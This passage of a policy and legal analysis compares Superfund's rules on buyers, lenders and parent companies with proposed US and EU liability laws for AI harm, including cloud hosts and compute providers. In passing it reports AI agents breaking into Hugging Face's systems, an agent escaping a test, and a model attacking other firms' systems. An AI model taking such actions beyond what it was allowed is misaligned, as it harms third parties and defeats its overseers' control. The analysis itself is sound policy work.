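An economist might object that the exemption is unnecessary because the sale price can account for the buyer's liability. If a site would be worth $5 million clean and needs $3 million of work, a liable buyer can offer $2 million. The sale goes ahead, and the seller bears the cost. Chang and Sigman (2005), in *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields*, examine why this objection can fail.

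One reason is that the seller knows more about the contamination than the buyer, so the buyer suspects any site for sale is badly contaminated. Another is that a sale attracts regulators' attention. An owner who leaves a site locked up may never hear from the EPA, whereas new construction requires soil tests and permits.

A sale can also fall through because the seller is poor. An owner with almost no money loses little if the EPA sends a $3 million bill, but a wealthy buyer would have to pay it. The sale therefore raises the total that the buyer and seller together can expect to pay. Joint and several liability can raise it further, because the buyer may also have to cover orphan shares.

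Sigman (2010), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, tested how far prices adjust. States have their own versions of Superfund for sites that the federal programme does not cover, and they changed their rules at different times. Between 1989 and 2000 thirteen states adopted joint and several liability, while two states and the District of Columbia dropped it. Sigman compared prices and vacancy rates for industrial land in about a hundred cities before and after such changes, using local estate agents' estimates.

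In city centres, joint and several liability lowered prices by about 16%. That drop was not enough to keep the land in use, and liability raised the vacancy rate by 39%, from roughly 10% of industrial property to 14%. Suburban land, which is less likely to be contaminated, showed neither effect.

A second set of data came from surveys in which 376 cities and towns reported their brownfields. Those in states with joint and several liability had 90% more brownfield land than the others. This figure is much less reliable because it compares different states at about the same time, and because each city or town used its own definition of a brownfield.

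The vacancy result is the best supported of the three. When Sigman allows for changes in cities' populations and economies, the estimated fall in prices shrinks to about 9% and could be due to chance. States might also have changed their rules for reasons connected with their land markets, and her attempt to correct for this gave estimates too imprecise to show whether it affected the results.

Strict liability had no detectable effect on prices or vacancy. Sigman suggests that the standard of care under negligence may have been so demanding that few owners of old sites could meet it anyway. The risk of paying for other people's waste seems to have kept land empty. She concludes that protecting only buyers from joint and several liability might be better than relaxing it for everyone, because the rule also gives the government more money for clean-ups and may encourage settlements.

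### What protecting buyers does to sellers

Protecting buyers from liability could make owners careless. Suppose a site would be worth $10 million clean, and a buyer sees a one-in-five chance of a $30 million clean-up bill. If the buyer would be liable, the site sells for about $4 million. A new spill that raised the chance to three in ten would cut the price by another $3 million, so an owner who hopes to sell has a reason to prevent it. If the buyer is exempt, the spill barely affects the price. The owner remains liable to the government for waste dumped while it owned the site, but that liability does not deter a firm that cannot pay.

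But the exemption also gives a struggling firm more reason to take care if the land is its main asset. It raises the value of the land from about $4 million to nearly $10 million, even if the owner's own liability for old waste stays the same, so the firm has almost $6 million more to lose if a new accident ruins the land. In Shavell's terms, the exemption increases *y*, the assets at stake.

Theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. The finance scholar Jason Chen studied the 2002 exemption, and his findings changed as the work developed. Early conference posters, titled *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, reported a 14–25% rise in ground pollution at companies that had recently broken the terms of a loan, compared with companies that had not. Chen argued that breaking the terms gives lenders more power over a company, which they normally use to protect the resale value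 of any contaminated land they hold as collateral. Once buyers were exempt, contamination reduced that value less, so lenders had less reason to limit it. The exemption made little difference among companies that had kept to their loan terms, so the posters are not strong evidence that protecting buyers increases pollution in general.

In the published paper, *Redeploying dirty assets*, Chen (2025) instead found that the exemption reduced toxic emissions, lowered firms' risk of bankruptcy and increased their value. Firms in poor financial health and firms with few assets accounted for the decline in emissions, as one would expect if the higher value of their land gave them more to lose. Chen's 2023 dissertation, *Three essays on environmental, social, and governance*, had already reported the same fall in pollution and an increase in sales of industrial land.

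The published result should replace the 14–25% figure, but it deserves less confidence than the results for parents. The posters and the paper could both be right, because pollution can fall across all firms while rising among those that have broken their loan terms. But the posters reported more pollution at one group of troubled firms, while the paper attributes the overall improvement to firms in weak financial health. Because the answer depends so much on the definition of a troubled firm, a study of a different reform would be useful.

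If Chen's published result holds, the apparent conflict with Sigman's study disappears, because exempting buyers would both bring idle land back into use and reduce pollution. The result is harder to reconcile with Akey and Appel, who found that protecting parent companies increased pollution. The most likely explanation is that parents have more control over the polluter. A parent approves the spending on tanks and filters before anything leaks, while a future buyer of the land can influence the owner only through the price it might one day pay. Chen makes a similar argument in the dissertation, that shareholders and creditors have ways to monitor a polluter that purchasers lack.

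This argument covers buyers who arrive after the harm and have no ties to the polluter. It is weaker when an owner chooses a buyer to get rid of a liability. In 2016 the utility American Electric Power paid a limited liability company $92 million to take over its closed Tanners Creek power station in Indiana and responsibility for the contamination. Inside Climate News reports that the developer behind the buyer has made similar deals with chemical manufacturers and owners of toxic dumps. A specialist may well clean up such a site more cheaply than a utility would. But if the $92 million runs out, a company set up to hold one property may have no other money for the cleanup.

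Sales of working plants raise a similar worry. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that firms under environmental pressure sold polluting plants to firms under less pressure, often existing business partners. The plants polluted as much as before, while the sellers' environmental ratings improved. Superfund limits what a seller can gain from such a deal, because a private contract can decide which firm pays but cannot release the seller from its liability to the government. That protection lasts only while the seller stays in business and can pay.

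## Whom AI liability laws and bills reach

Superfund lists the kinds of firm that must pay for a contaminated site. No US statute contains such a list for harm from AI, although several bills and drafts from 2025 and 2026 would create one. The European Union's revised law on defective products contains one and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The bills, drafts and EU law all reach developers, and most also reach deployers. Few clearly reach a cloud host, and none clearly reaches an investor or lender that stays out of management.

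### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules, arguing that existing liability law would work better. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, agrees, and that Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

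It is unclear whom existing law would hold liable. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. Victims can sue for negligence, but Eastland found few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how much blame belongs to the user. Law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that companies hosting a model may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to harm. Bessent's word "creators" most naturally means developers, so a host's liability under the administration's approach would depend on ordinary common-law claims.

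Some proposals would narrow liability. The Fulcrum describes a national standard under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. If Congress adopted this standard, victims of a virus that a terrorist made with an AI model's help might have no claim against the developer.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September, after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. "If you break it, you pay for it", Hawley said at a hearing that week (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

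The bill would amend the hacking statute to cover operators and developers of agents. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage, and that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. The developer's standard is close to negligence, with criminal penalties added. Press accounts of the bill do not mention suppliers or investors. A cloud host might count as an operator, depending on how the bill defines the term, but the knowledge requirement would protect a host that did not know what its customers' agents were doing.

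At the same hearing, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a similar draft bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Neither account mentions any defendant other than developers.

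An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, has separate sections on developers and deployers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. A deployer could therefore remain in the case if the developer cannot pay, which is the closest any of the congressional proposals comes to residual liability. But the deployer would be a business that uses AI, such as a hospital or a small retailer, and these are much less able to pay for a catastrophe than a cloud company.

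The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, as Superfund did. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits (Senate Judiciary Committee). That would make them easier to sue, though not necessarily easier to collect from. A March 2026 draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

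### Two model bills for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two bills for state legislatures to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability for the largest harms. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would bring frontier models under each state's existing law on defective products. The two bills list very different defendants.

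| Clause | Strict-liability bill | Product-liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | whatever state product liability law covers |
| What victims must prove | the model caused the harm | a defect, and that the defendant's conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm |
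| Who is a developer | a firm that used over 10²⁶ operations in a training run and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model | a firm that meets either condition |
| Cloud host | exempt | liable as a distributor or deployer |
| Provider of computing power for training | exempt if it does not "direct or materially shape" the model | not among the liable parties |
| Businesses and people that use the model | exempt | liable as deployers |
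| Passive investors and lenders | exempt | exempt |
| Joint and several liability | among developers | among developers, distributors and deployers |

Under the strict-liability bill, a start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply would owe nothing, because its training run would be too small. The Future of Life Institute (2026) lists start-ups among the firms it means to spare. But victims of poorly funded developers most need somebody else to pay. The bill would help them if the start-up had adapted a large company's downloadable model, because the large company would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of the model's release.

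The exemption for infrastructure providers could discourage them from requiring safety tests, a problem familiar from Superfund. A provider that required tests before renting out its chips might be "materially shaping" the model's evaluation, one of the activities the clause names, and so lose the exemption. Losing it might not matter, because the same section first exempts everyone except frontier developers that helped build the model, and the provider would also have to meet the definition of a developer before it owed anything. But a cautious lawyer would still advise the provider not to require the tests, and the bill offers it no benefit for requiring them.

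The product-liability bill gives a host mixed incentives about monitoring its customers. When dividing damages, a court must consider each defendant's access to information about the model's behaviour and risks, so a host that monitored its customers closely could bear a larger share. But when deciding whether the model was defective, the court must also consider whether firms along the chain had reasonable monitoring and safeguards, so a host's failure to monitor might count against it.

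A host might be said to "maintain" a model by running it and installing updates. That alone could make the host a developer, and so a manufacturer, under the product-liability bill, but not under the strict-liability bill, which also requires a large training run. The institute probably did not intend to treat hosts as manufacturers, since the product-liability bill separately defines a distributor to include a firm that hosts a model.

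Both bills cancel contracts that make other firms cover a developer's liability, but neither stops a host from requiring the developer to reimburse whatever the host has to pay. Large cloud companies would presumably insist on such an agreement. It would move the cost back to the developer if the developer were solvent, but would be worth little if the catastrophe had bankrupted the developer.

The exemptions in the strict-liability bill apply only to claims under that bill. Victims could still sue a host for negligence, whereas channelling would free suppliers from liability altogether. The bill also does not require insurance or create a common fund to cover what an insolvent developer cannot pay.

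Federal law might block both bills. In June, Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would bar certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models". The strict-liability bill seems more likely to be blocked, because it declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. The product-liability bill mostly extends general rules to a new product, although it also requires developers to keep testing records for six years.

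### A control test much like Superfund's

Both model bills treat a firm as a developer if it controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A passive investor or lender that does not exercise such authority is exempt. This is close to the secured creditor exemption as Congress rewrote it in 1996. A lender loses that exemption only if it takes over environmental decisions or runs the site as a manager would. An unused power to influence the business is not enough under either rule.

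Superfund also lists what a lender may do without becoming liable, such as inspecting a site. The model bills have no such list, and they count authority over evaluation as a form of control. A lender to an AI company that required an annual outside safety test would probably avoid liability. A lender that approved each test plan and could delay a release would be at greater risk of liability, although that kind of involvement might prevent harm.

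The bills also do not mention foreclosure. If a developer defaulted on a loan secured by a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the lender could take the weights and decide whether to release them. That control over a frontier model could make the lender a developer under the product-liability bill, even if it only wanted to sell the weights. The strict-liability bill would probably not cover the lender, since it had not trained the model. Banks faced similar uncertainty over contaminated land until Congress allowed them to foreclose and resell.

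Corporate parents would face the same test as lenders. As under *Bestfoods*, a parent that controls a research subsidiary's budget could probably keep it short of money and safety staff without becoming liable. Proposals to make controlling owners liable would close this gap.

Bellon found that pollution rose when Congress relieved lenders in three states of a stricter liability rule. This suggests that the model bills forgo a possible way to make AI developers more careful, which is to hold their lenders liable. The finding does not imply that the bills would make developers less careful than they are now, because their lenders have no comparable liability for the bills to remove.

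### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes a manufacturer strictly liable for damage from a defective product. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. A model already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software, unless an update substantially changes the model.

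Claimants must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and can relax the burden of proof where technical complexity makes it excessively hard to meet. A developer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a great deal for models whose dangerous behaviour appears only after release.

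Other firms can be liable alongside the manufacturer:

- The maker of a defective component is liable if the manufacturer included or approved the component and it made the whole product defective. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If there is neither, liability passes to the firm that stores and dispatches the product.
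- A distributor is liable if victims cannot identify any of these parties within the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces face a similar rule.

Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Investors and lenders are not on the list.

A cloud host could be liable under the Directive as a component maker or as an importer. A hosted model cannot work without the host's servers, so hosting fits the definition of a related service, which the Directive treats as a component. The host would be liable as a component maker only if its own service were defective, for example if weak security let an intruder alter the model, and not if it reliably served a dangerous model. A host could also be the importer if its European company were the first to offer a US developer's model commercially in the EU.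 As importer, it would be liable for the model's defects even if its servers had worked perfectly. If the developer's own European subsidiary offered the model first, the subsidiary would be the importer. The host would then be at most a distributor and could avoid liability by naming the subsidiary. Courts have not yet decided how these categories apply to AI hosting. The Directive's preamble excludes ordinary internet access from related services, and hosts could argue that their service is similar.

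Making importers and distributors liable ensures that victims have someone to sue in Europe, but the defendant may be unable to pay. A distributor can meet the Directive's requirements by naming an importer, even one with almost no money. If the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist, the Directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

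### One catastrophe under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion trains a large frontier model on one company's cloud, and a second cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it. The model causes $5 billion of property damage, $4 billion to businesses and $1 billion to households. The second cloud company had ignored repeated warnings that the model was attacking other firms' systems.

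Under the strict-liability bill, the damage is well above the $1 billion threshold, so the developer owes all $5 billion however careful it was. It pays the $2 billion it has, and victims get 40 cents on the dollar. Both cloud companies are exempt. (If the damage had been $900 million and nobody had been hurt, with no disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would not have been liable under the bill at all.)

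Under the product-liability bill, victims must prove that the model was defective and that the host's failure to act was a proximate cause of the damage. If they succeed, a court might assign 80% of the responsibility for $5 billion in damage to the developer and 20% to the host. If the developer can pay only $2 billion of its $4 billion share, the host pays the remaining $2 billion as well as its own $1 billion. The bill supports this result by letting a firm that has paid seek contribution from the others, a right that would be largely pointless if each firm owed only its own share. The host might still argue that it owes only $1 billion, since the bill makes each firm liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause.

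The Directive covers much less of the damage. Only individuals can claim under it for their own losses, and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The businesses' $4 billion therefore falls outside it. If the model is defective, the developer owes the households $1 billion and can afford to pay them.

| | Strict-liability bill ($ billion) | Product-liability bill ($ billion) | EU Directive ($ billion) |
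|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Company that hosted the model pays | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Company whose cloud trained the model pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage left uncompensated | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The European result changes if the businesses also win, under national negligence law. Claims would then total $5 billion against the developer's $2 billion, and the households would get $400 million if all claims ranked equally. The host would owe them the other $600 million if it were the importer. If it were not, they would lose that sum unless the importer was another solvent firm or their country had set up a compensation scheme.

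Victims recover the most under the product-liability bill in this example only because they could prove their case. If they could not prove a defect, they would get nothing under that bill but $2 billion under the strict-liability bill. A state could enact both, since each preserves claims under other laws. Victims could then collect the developer's money without proving a defect and pursue the host for the rest.

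The company that supplied the computing power for training pays nothing under any of the three. The Directive covers firms whose components or services form part of the finished product, and chips used only for training are more like the machine tools in a car factory, which don't become part of the car. To collect from that company, victims would have to show under ordinary tort law that it was careless in renting out its chips.

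## Compute providers and cloud hosts

A court could find a company negligent for renting out its chips only if the company could have discovered a danger and acted on it. Extended liability can lead a third party to improve safety under much the same conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can cut off a customer almost immediately, but unless the customer lets them inspect its model, they know little about it beyond how much computing power it uses.

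### What providers can see and do

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for compute providers in helping governments enforce rules on AI developers. As securers, providers would protect models from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would log who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers told regulators. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers that broke the rules. The proposal was meant to improve regulation rather than compensate victims, but a provider would need the same information to manage its own liability.

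When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the job uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably also tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and estimate the total computation. The provider would need access to the developer's code and data to find out what data the developer was using or whether it had run a particular safety test. A developer might also hide a large training run by splitting it between accounts or providers.

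Once the model is trained, how much the provider can see of its use depends on the service it sells. If a customer rents bare servers and runs its own model on them, the provider still sees little more than billing records and traffic volume. A cloud host that runs the model itself handles every request and answer, so it could in principle notice a user who keeps asking about viruses. But many business customers send the host confidential material and expect it not to read it, and European privacy law restricts what the host may do with personal data.

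Confidential computing could further limit what compute providers can see. It keeps a customer's data encrypted even while chips process it, so the provider's own staff cannot read it. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology will let a developer prove it ran a test without showing the provider its model, though this needs more research.

The amount of computing a developer uses, which a provider can measure, is a poor guide to safety. Two developers could run up identical bills, one after months of testing and the other after none. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that more efficient methods may allow dangerous models to emerge from modest amounts of computing. Removing the safeguards from a finished model also takes far less computing than training it. In the earlier example, the supplier's charge encouraged care only because the supplier could see whether the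 developer had taken the precaution. A provider that sees only the volume of computing has to charge careful and careless developers the same amount for the same usage.

Even the firm running an AI agent may not notice what the agent is doing. The law professor Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. An outside host would have known less about what the agents were supposed to be doing, but it might still have spotted the attack from the traffic, since cloud companies already look for hacked servers that are attacking others.

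Acting on a suspicion is technically simple. Curl and Rozenshtein compare cutting off a cloud customer to freezing a bank account, and Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could disable a system that was behaving like a computer worm. But suspending a customer can be very expensive. If a provider earned $1.25 billion a month from a developer, as SpaceX does from Anthropic, and was liable for up to $400 billion, it would gain from a month's suspension only if it thought this cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.3 percentage points. It might also lose the customer permanently. Stopping a training run also achieves little if the developer has saved its progress and can find chips elsewhere.

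### What the US has required since 2024

The US government has mainly taken up the record-keeping and identity checks, mostly for foreign customers. A 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An order from his first term, issued in 2021, had also called for identity checks, and in March 2026 Curl and Rozenshtein described the requirements as in flux. They listed another Commerce Department rule, proposed in September 2024, as not yet final. It would make cloud providers and their clients report the results of safety tests.

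Export controls have gone further. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the US government set up a programme in October 2024 for approved foreign data centres, which must report twice a year on their chips and computing. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), companies can get licences to export certain advanced chips to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

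In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, extended its controls on advanced chips to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to firms based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals the capacity of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

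To comply, a data centre has to trace a customer's ultimate parent company and add up the chips it uses, sometimes across several sites. This is demanding record keeping, and the rule is too new to know how well companies will do it. Whether a provider needs a licence depends on where the customer is based, so it may need one to serve a Chinese company with excellent safety practices but not a reckless American one. Having providers verify domestic customers' safety tests, or cut off developers that skip them, is still only a proposal.

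### Claims that victims could bring now

A victim's most straightforward claim would be that the provider's own security was careless. Suppose a provider left a known flaw in a data centre's security unrepaired, and intruders exploited it to steal a model, which they then used to attack a hospital. The hospital could sue the provider over its own conduct, without having to show that it was liable for a customer's conduct.

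Holding a provider liable for what a customer did is harder, because US courts do not generally require one party to control another. One exception is negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver can be liable for the crash. A host might be liable on the same principle if it kept serving a model after repeated warnings that the model was attacking other firms. However, courts developed the rule in cases about dangerous objects such as cars and guns, and it is unsettled whether the rule covers computing services.

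The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) makes aiding and abetting an unpromising claim against compute providers. A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and one victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing, and the companies had at most failed to stop the group's members, whom they treated like other users. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a service.

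A cloud host is usually closer to an AI developer than Twitter was to the Islamic State. Twitter had a huge number of users and screened almost none of their posts in advance, whereas a host may send engineers to help a large developer fit its model to the host's chips. Such work would make it easier for victims to prove that the host helped substantially, but they would still have to prove that it knowingly helped with a particular wrong, and in an accident there may be no such wrong. A developer whose agent escapes from a test has at most been careless, and a host that didn't know about the carelessness can hardly have consciously taken part in it.

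The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) protects service providers even more strongly, though only in copyright cases. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years that subscribers were illegally sharing music. It permanently cut off 32 subscribers for doing so, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable. The Court reasoned that a provider contributes to infringement only if it encourages infringement or sells a service with no substantial lawful use, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough.

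Courts may not apply that test to AI, because the majority was interpreting copyright precedents. Claims over an AI disaster would arise mostly under state tort law, which state courts can develop differently. If courts did apply the test, a cloud host would almost never be liable for a customer's wrongs, since cloud computing has many lawful uses.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's test. She pointed out that it would let an internet provider safely connect a customer who announced that another company had just cut him off for piracy. She would have kept liability for a provider that knows specifically enough what its help will lead to, like a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone. She cited a 2025 ruling that gun makers were not liable for dealers' illegal sales to traffickers,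 even though the makers knew some such sales took place, partly because Mexico had not identified particular sales. The weakness of her approach is that a host is safest if it knows in general that some customers misuse its service but never learns the details. Under the majority's test, a host risks nothing whether it learns the details or ignores them, which is close to the position of lenders after the 1996 Act.

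Hosts might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. The Supreme Court avoided interpreting it in a companion case to *Taamneh*, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. It is also unclear whether a model's output counts as somebody else's content.

Product liability law offers victims little against a firm that only supplies chips. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, the seller of a sound component is not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration caused the defect. A chip that calculates correctly is a sound component, and rented computing may not be a product at all. The exception might cover a provider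 whose engineers helped design the system that serves a model. If so, the provider's lawyers would have a reason to keep those engineers away from safety decisions, much as *Fleet Factors* gave banks a reason to keep out of their borrowers' factories.

Under any of these claims, victims must also prove what happened, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that harm from AI is hard to trace to particular design choices. A provider's logs could be useful evidence, whether or not the provider is liable. So far victims have had an easier defendant than the provider. The hacking lawsuit described in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) is over attacks by OpenAI's own agents.

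### How cloud contracts divide the loss

A provider that lost such a case would seek reimbursement under its contract with the developer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long required customers to cover Amazon's losses when outsiders sue over how the customer used the service. If a host paid victims $20 billion and recovered 25 cents on the dollar from a bankrupt developer, it would still lose $15 billion. Amazon's agreement has also limited what Amazon owes a customer to roughly a year's fees. That limit applies when the provider's failure damages the developer, but it does not bind victims.

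The largest developers negotiate their own terms, most of which are secret. Newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (neoclouds) often write contracts in a hurry, according to Lawyer Monthly, and the terms are still changing. Courts may therefore have to divide losses that neither side considered when signing.

A liable provider would have reason to add conditions to its contracts, such as independent tests before a model's release, prompt notice of incidents, proof of insurance, or money set aside for victims. This is the best reply to the objection that providers cannot see enough of what their customers do, because customers could agree to hand over most of the missing information. A start-up would probably have to accept such conditions, but a developer about to spend tens of billions of dollars could take its business to a provider that asked for less.

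### Porcaro's proposal and the case for liability

Porcaro wants courts or state legislatures to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The provider hosting a model and the person or firm using it might then be jointly and severally liable for any harm, however careful they had been. Juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months, and AI companies could not leave the public to pay for their accidents.

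Porcaro accepts that these claims could fail in court. Courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to physical injury and property damage, and would have to stretch it to cover stolen data. An activity also usually has to be uncommon to qualify, and using AI on a cloud service is now ordinary office work. The proposal leaves an odd gap because it covers only hosts and users. OpenAI would be liable for models it runs itself, but a developer that released a model for others to host and use would not be. Since most users have far less money than a large cloud company, the host would usually pay.

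Joint liability would appeal to victims because they would not have to work out which firm was responsible for the harm. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that nearly all AI products depend on infrastructure from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that responsibility can get lost when many firms contribute to a product. All three companies are American, so US courts can reach them, and they have money that would survive a crash in the AI industry. They also already measure their customers' use closely to bill for it.

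### Objections to charging providers

Providers sell the same servers to film studios, banks and hospitals, and it seems unfair to hold them liable for every use. The Supreme Court found Shell not liable at Arvin on similar grounds. The comparison is weaker for a very large training run, because few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips for months, and the provider knows roughly what they are building.

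Privacy is a more serious problem. A provider worried about liability would want to monitor its customers' systems, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed monitoring could expose trade secrets such as training techniques. Google hosts Anthropic's models while developing its own, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse such monitoring. An independent tester could instead inspect the model and tell the host only whether it had passed. Curl and Rozenshtein also worry that officials with power over access to computing could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes. That danger comes mainly from letting officials order a cut-off, which liability alone does not do.

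Small developers would probably pay proportionally more. If vetting a customer costs $100,000, it adds 0.1% to the price of a $100 million training run and 50% to the price of a $200,000 one. A law could exempt small customers, and Heim and colleagues limit the burden by focusing on frontier models. However, an exemption would prevent victims from collecting from the provider in the cases where the developer is least able to pay.

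Some developers would also switch to providers in countries with weaker rules, and Curl and Rozenshtein expect governments that want technological independence to build data centres partly to escape American oversight. The richest developers could buy their own chips. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to in-house computing too. This makes sense for record keeping, but making a company liable as its own provider adds nothing, because it is already liable as the developer. If provider liability made renting much more expensive, it could therefore push developers away from the independent providers whose money and scrutiny it was meant to add.

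Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Once a developer releases one, the company that supplied the training chips can no longer control it. A host can refuse to run it, but a determined group could run even a large model on its own server for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. The host may be the richest firm involved, so making it liable would help those victims a lot. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals can run the model without a host.

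### Three ways to make a provider liable

Suppose a developer that can pay $10 billion in damages causes $100 billion of harm, using computing power from a provider that makes $100 million in profit on the contract. The law could make the provider jointly liable for everything the developer cannot pay, cap its share (here at $5 billion), or make it fully liable only if it had neglected set duties such as checking its customer's identity. The last column gives the risk of catastrophe above which the provider would lose money on the contract at its current price.

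| Rule for the provider | Victims receive if it did its checks ($ billion) | Victims receive if it did not ($ billion) | Contract loses money above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint liability | 100 | 100 | 1 in 900 |
| Share capped at $5 billion | 15 | 15 | 1 in 50 |
| Liability only for breach of set duties | 10 | 100 | no limit, if it does the checks |

Full joint liability compensates victims best. It also gives the provider no reason to stay ignorant, because it pays whether or not it knew of the danger, as long as courts do not assign larger shares to firms that knew more. But providers may turn customers away. If a developer poses a 1% risk of catastrophe, the provider's expected liability would be $900 million, so it would have to raise its price by $800 million to break even. A price that high might be right for this developer, since the expected harm is $1 billion. But a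 provider that couldn't tell it from a developer ten times safer would either overcharge the safer one or refuse both. Large cloud companies might also leave the business to thinly funded neoclouds, which could not pay the damages.

A capped share keeps more providers in the market but leaves victims with $85 billion of losses. It does not reward ignorance either, but it gives the provider only a weak reason to investigate. A legislature could strengthen that reason by lowering the cap for providers that obtain independent test results. If the cap fell from $5 billion to $1 billion, a provider facing a 1% risk would save $40 million in expected liability, which would pay for a lot of testing. Superfund's rules did not offer lenders a reward of this kind.

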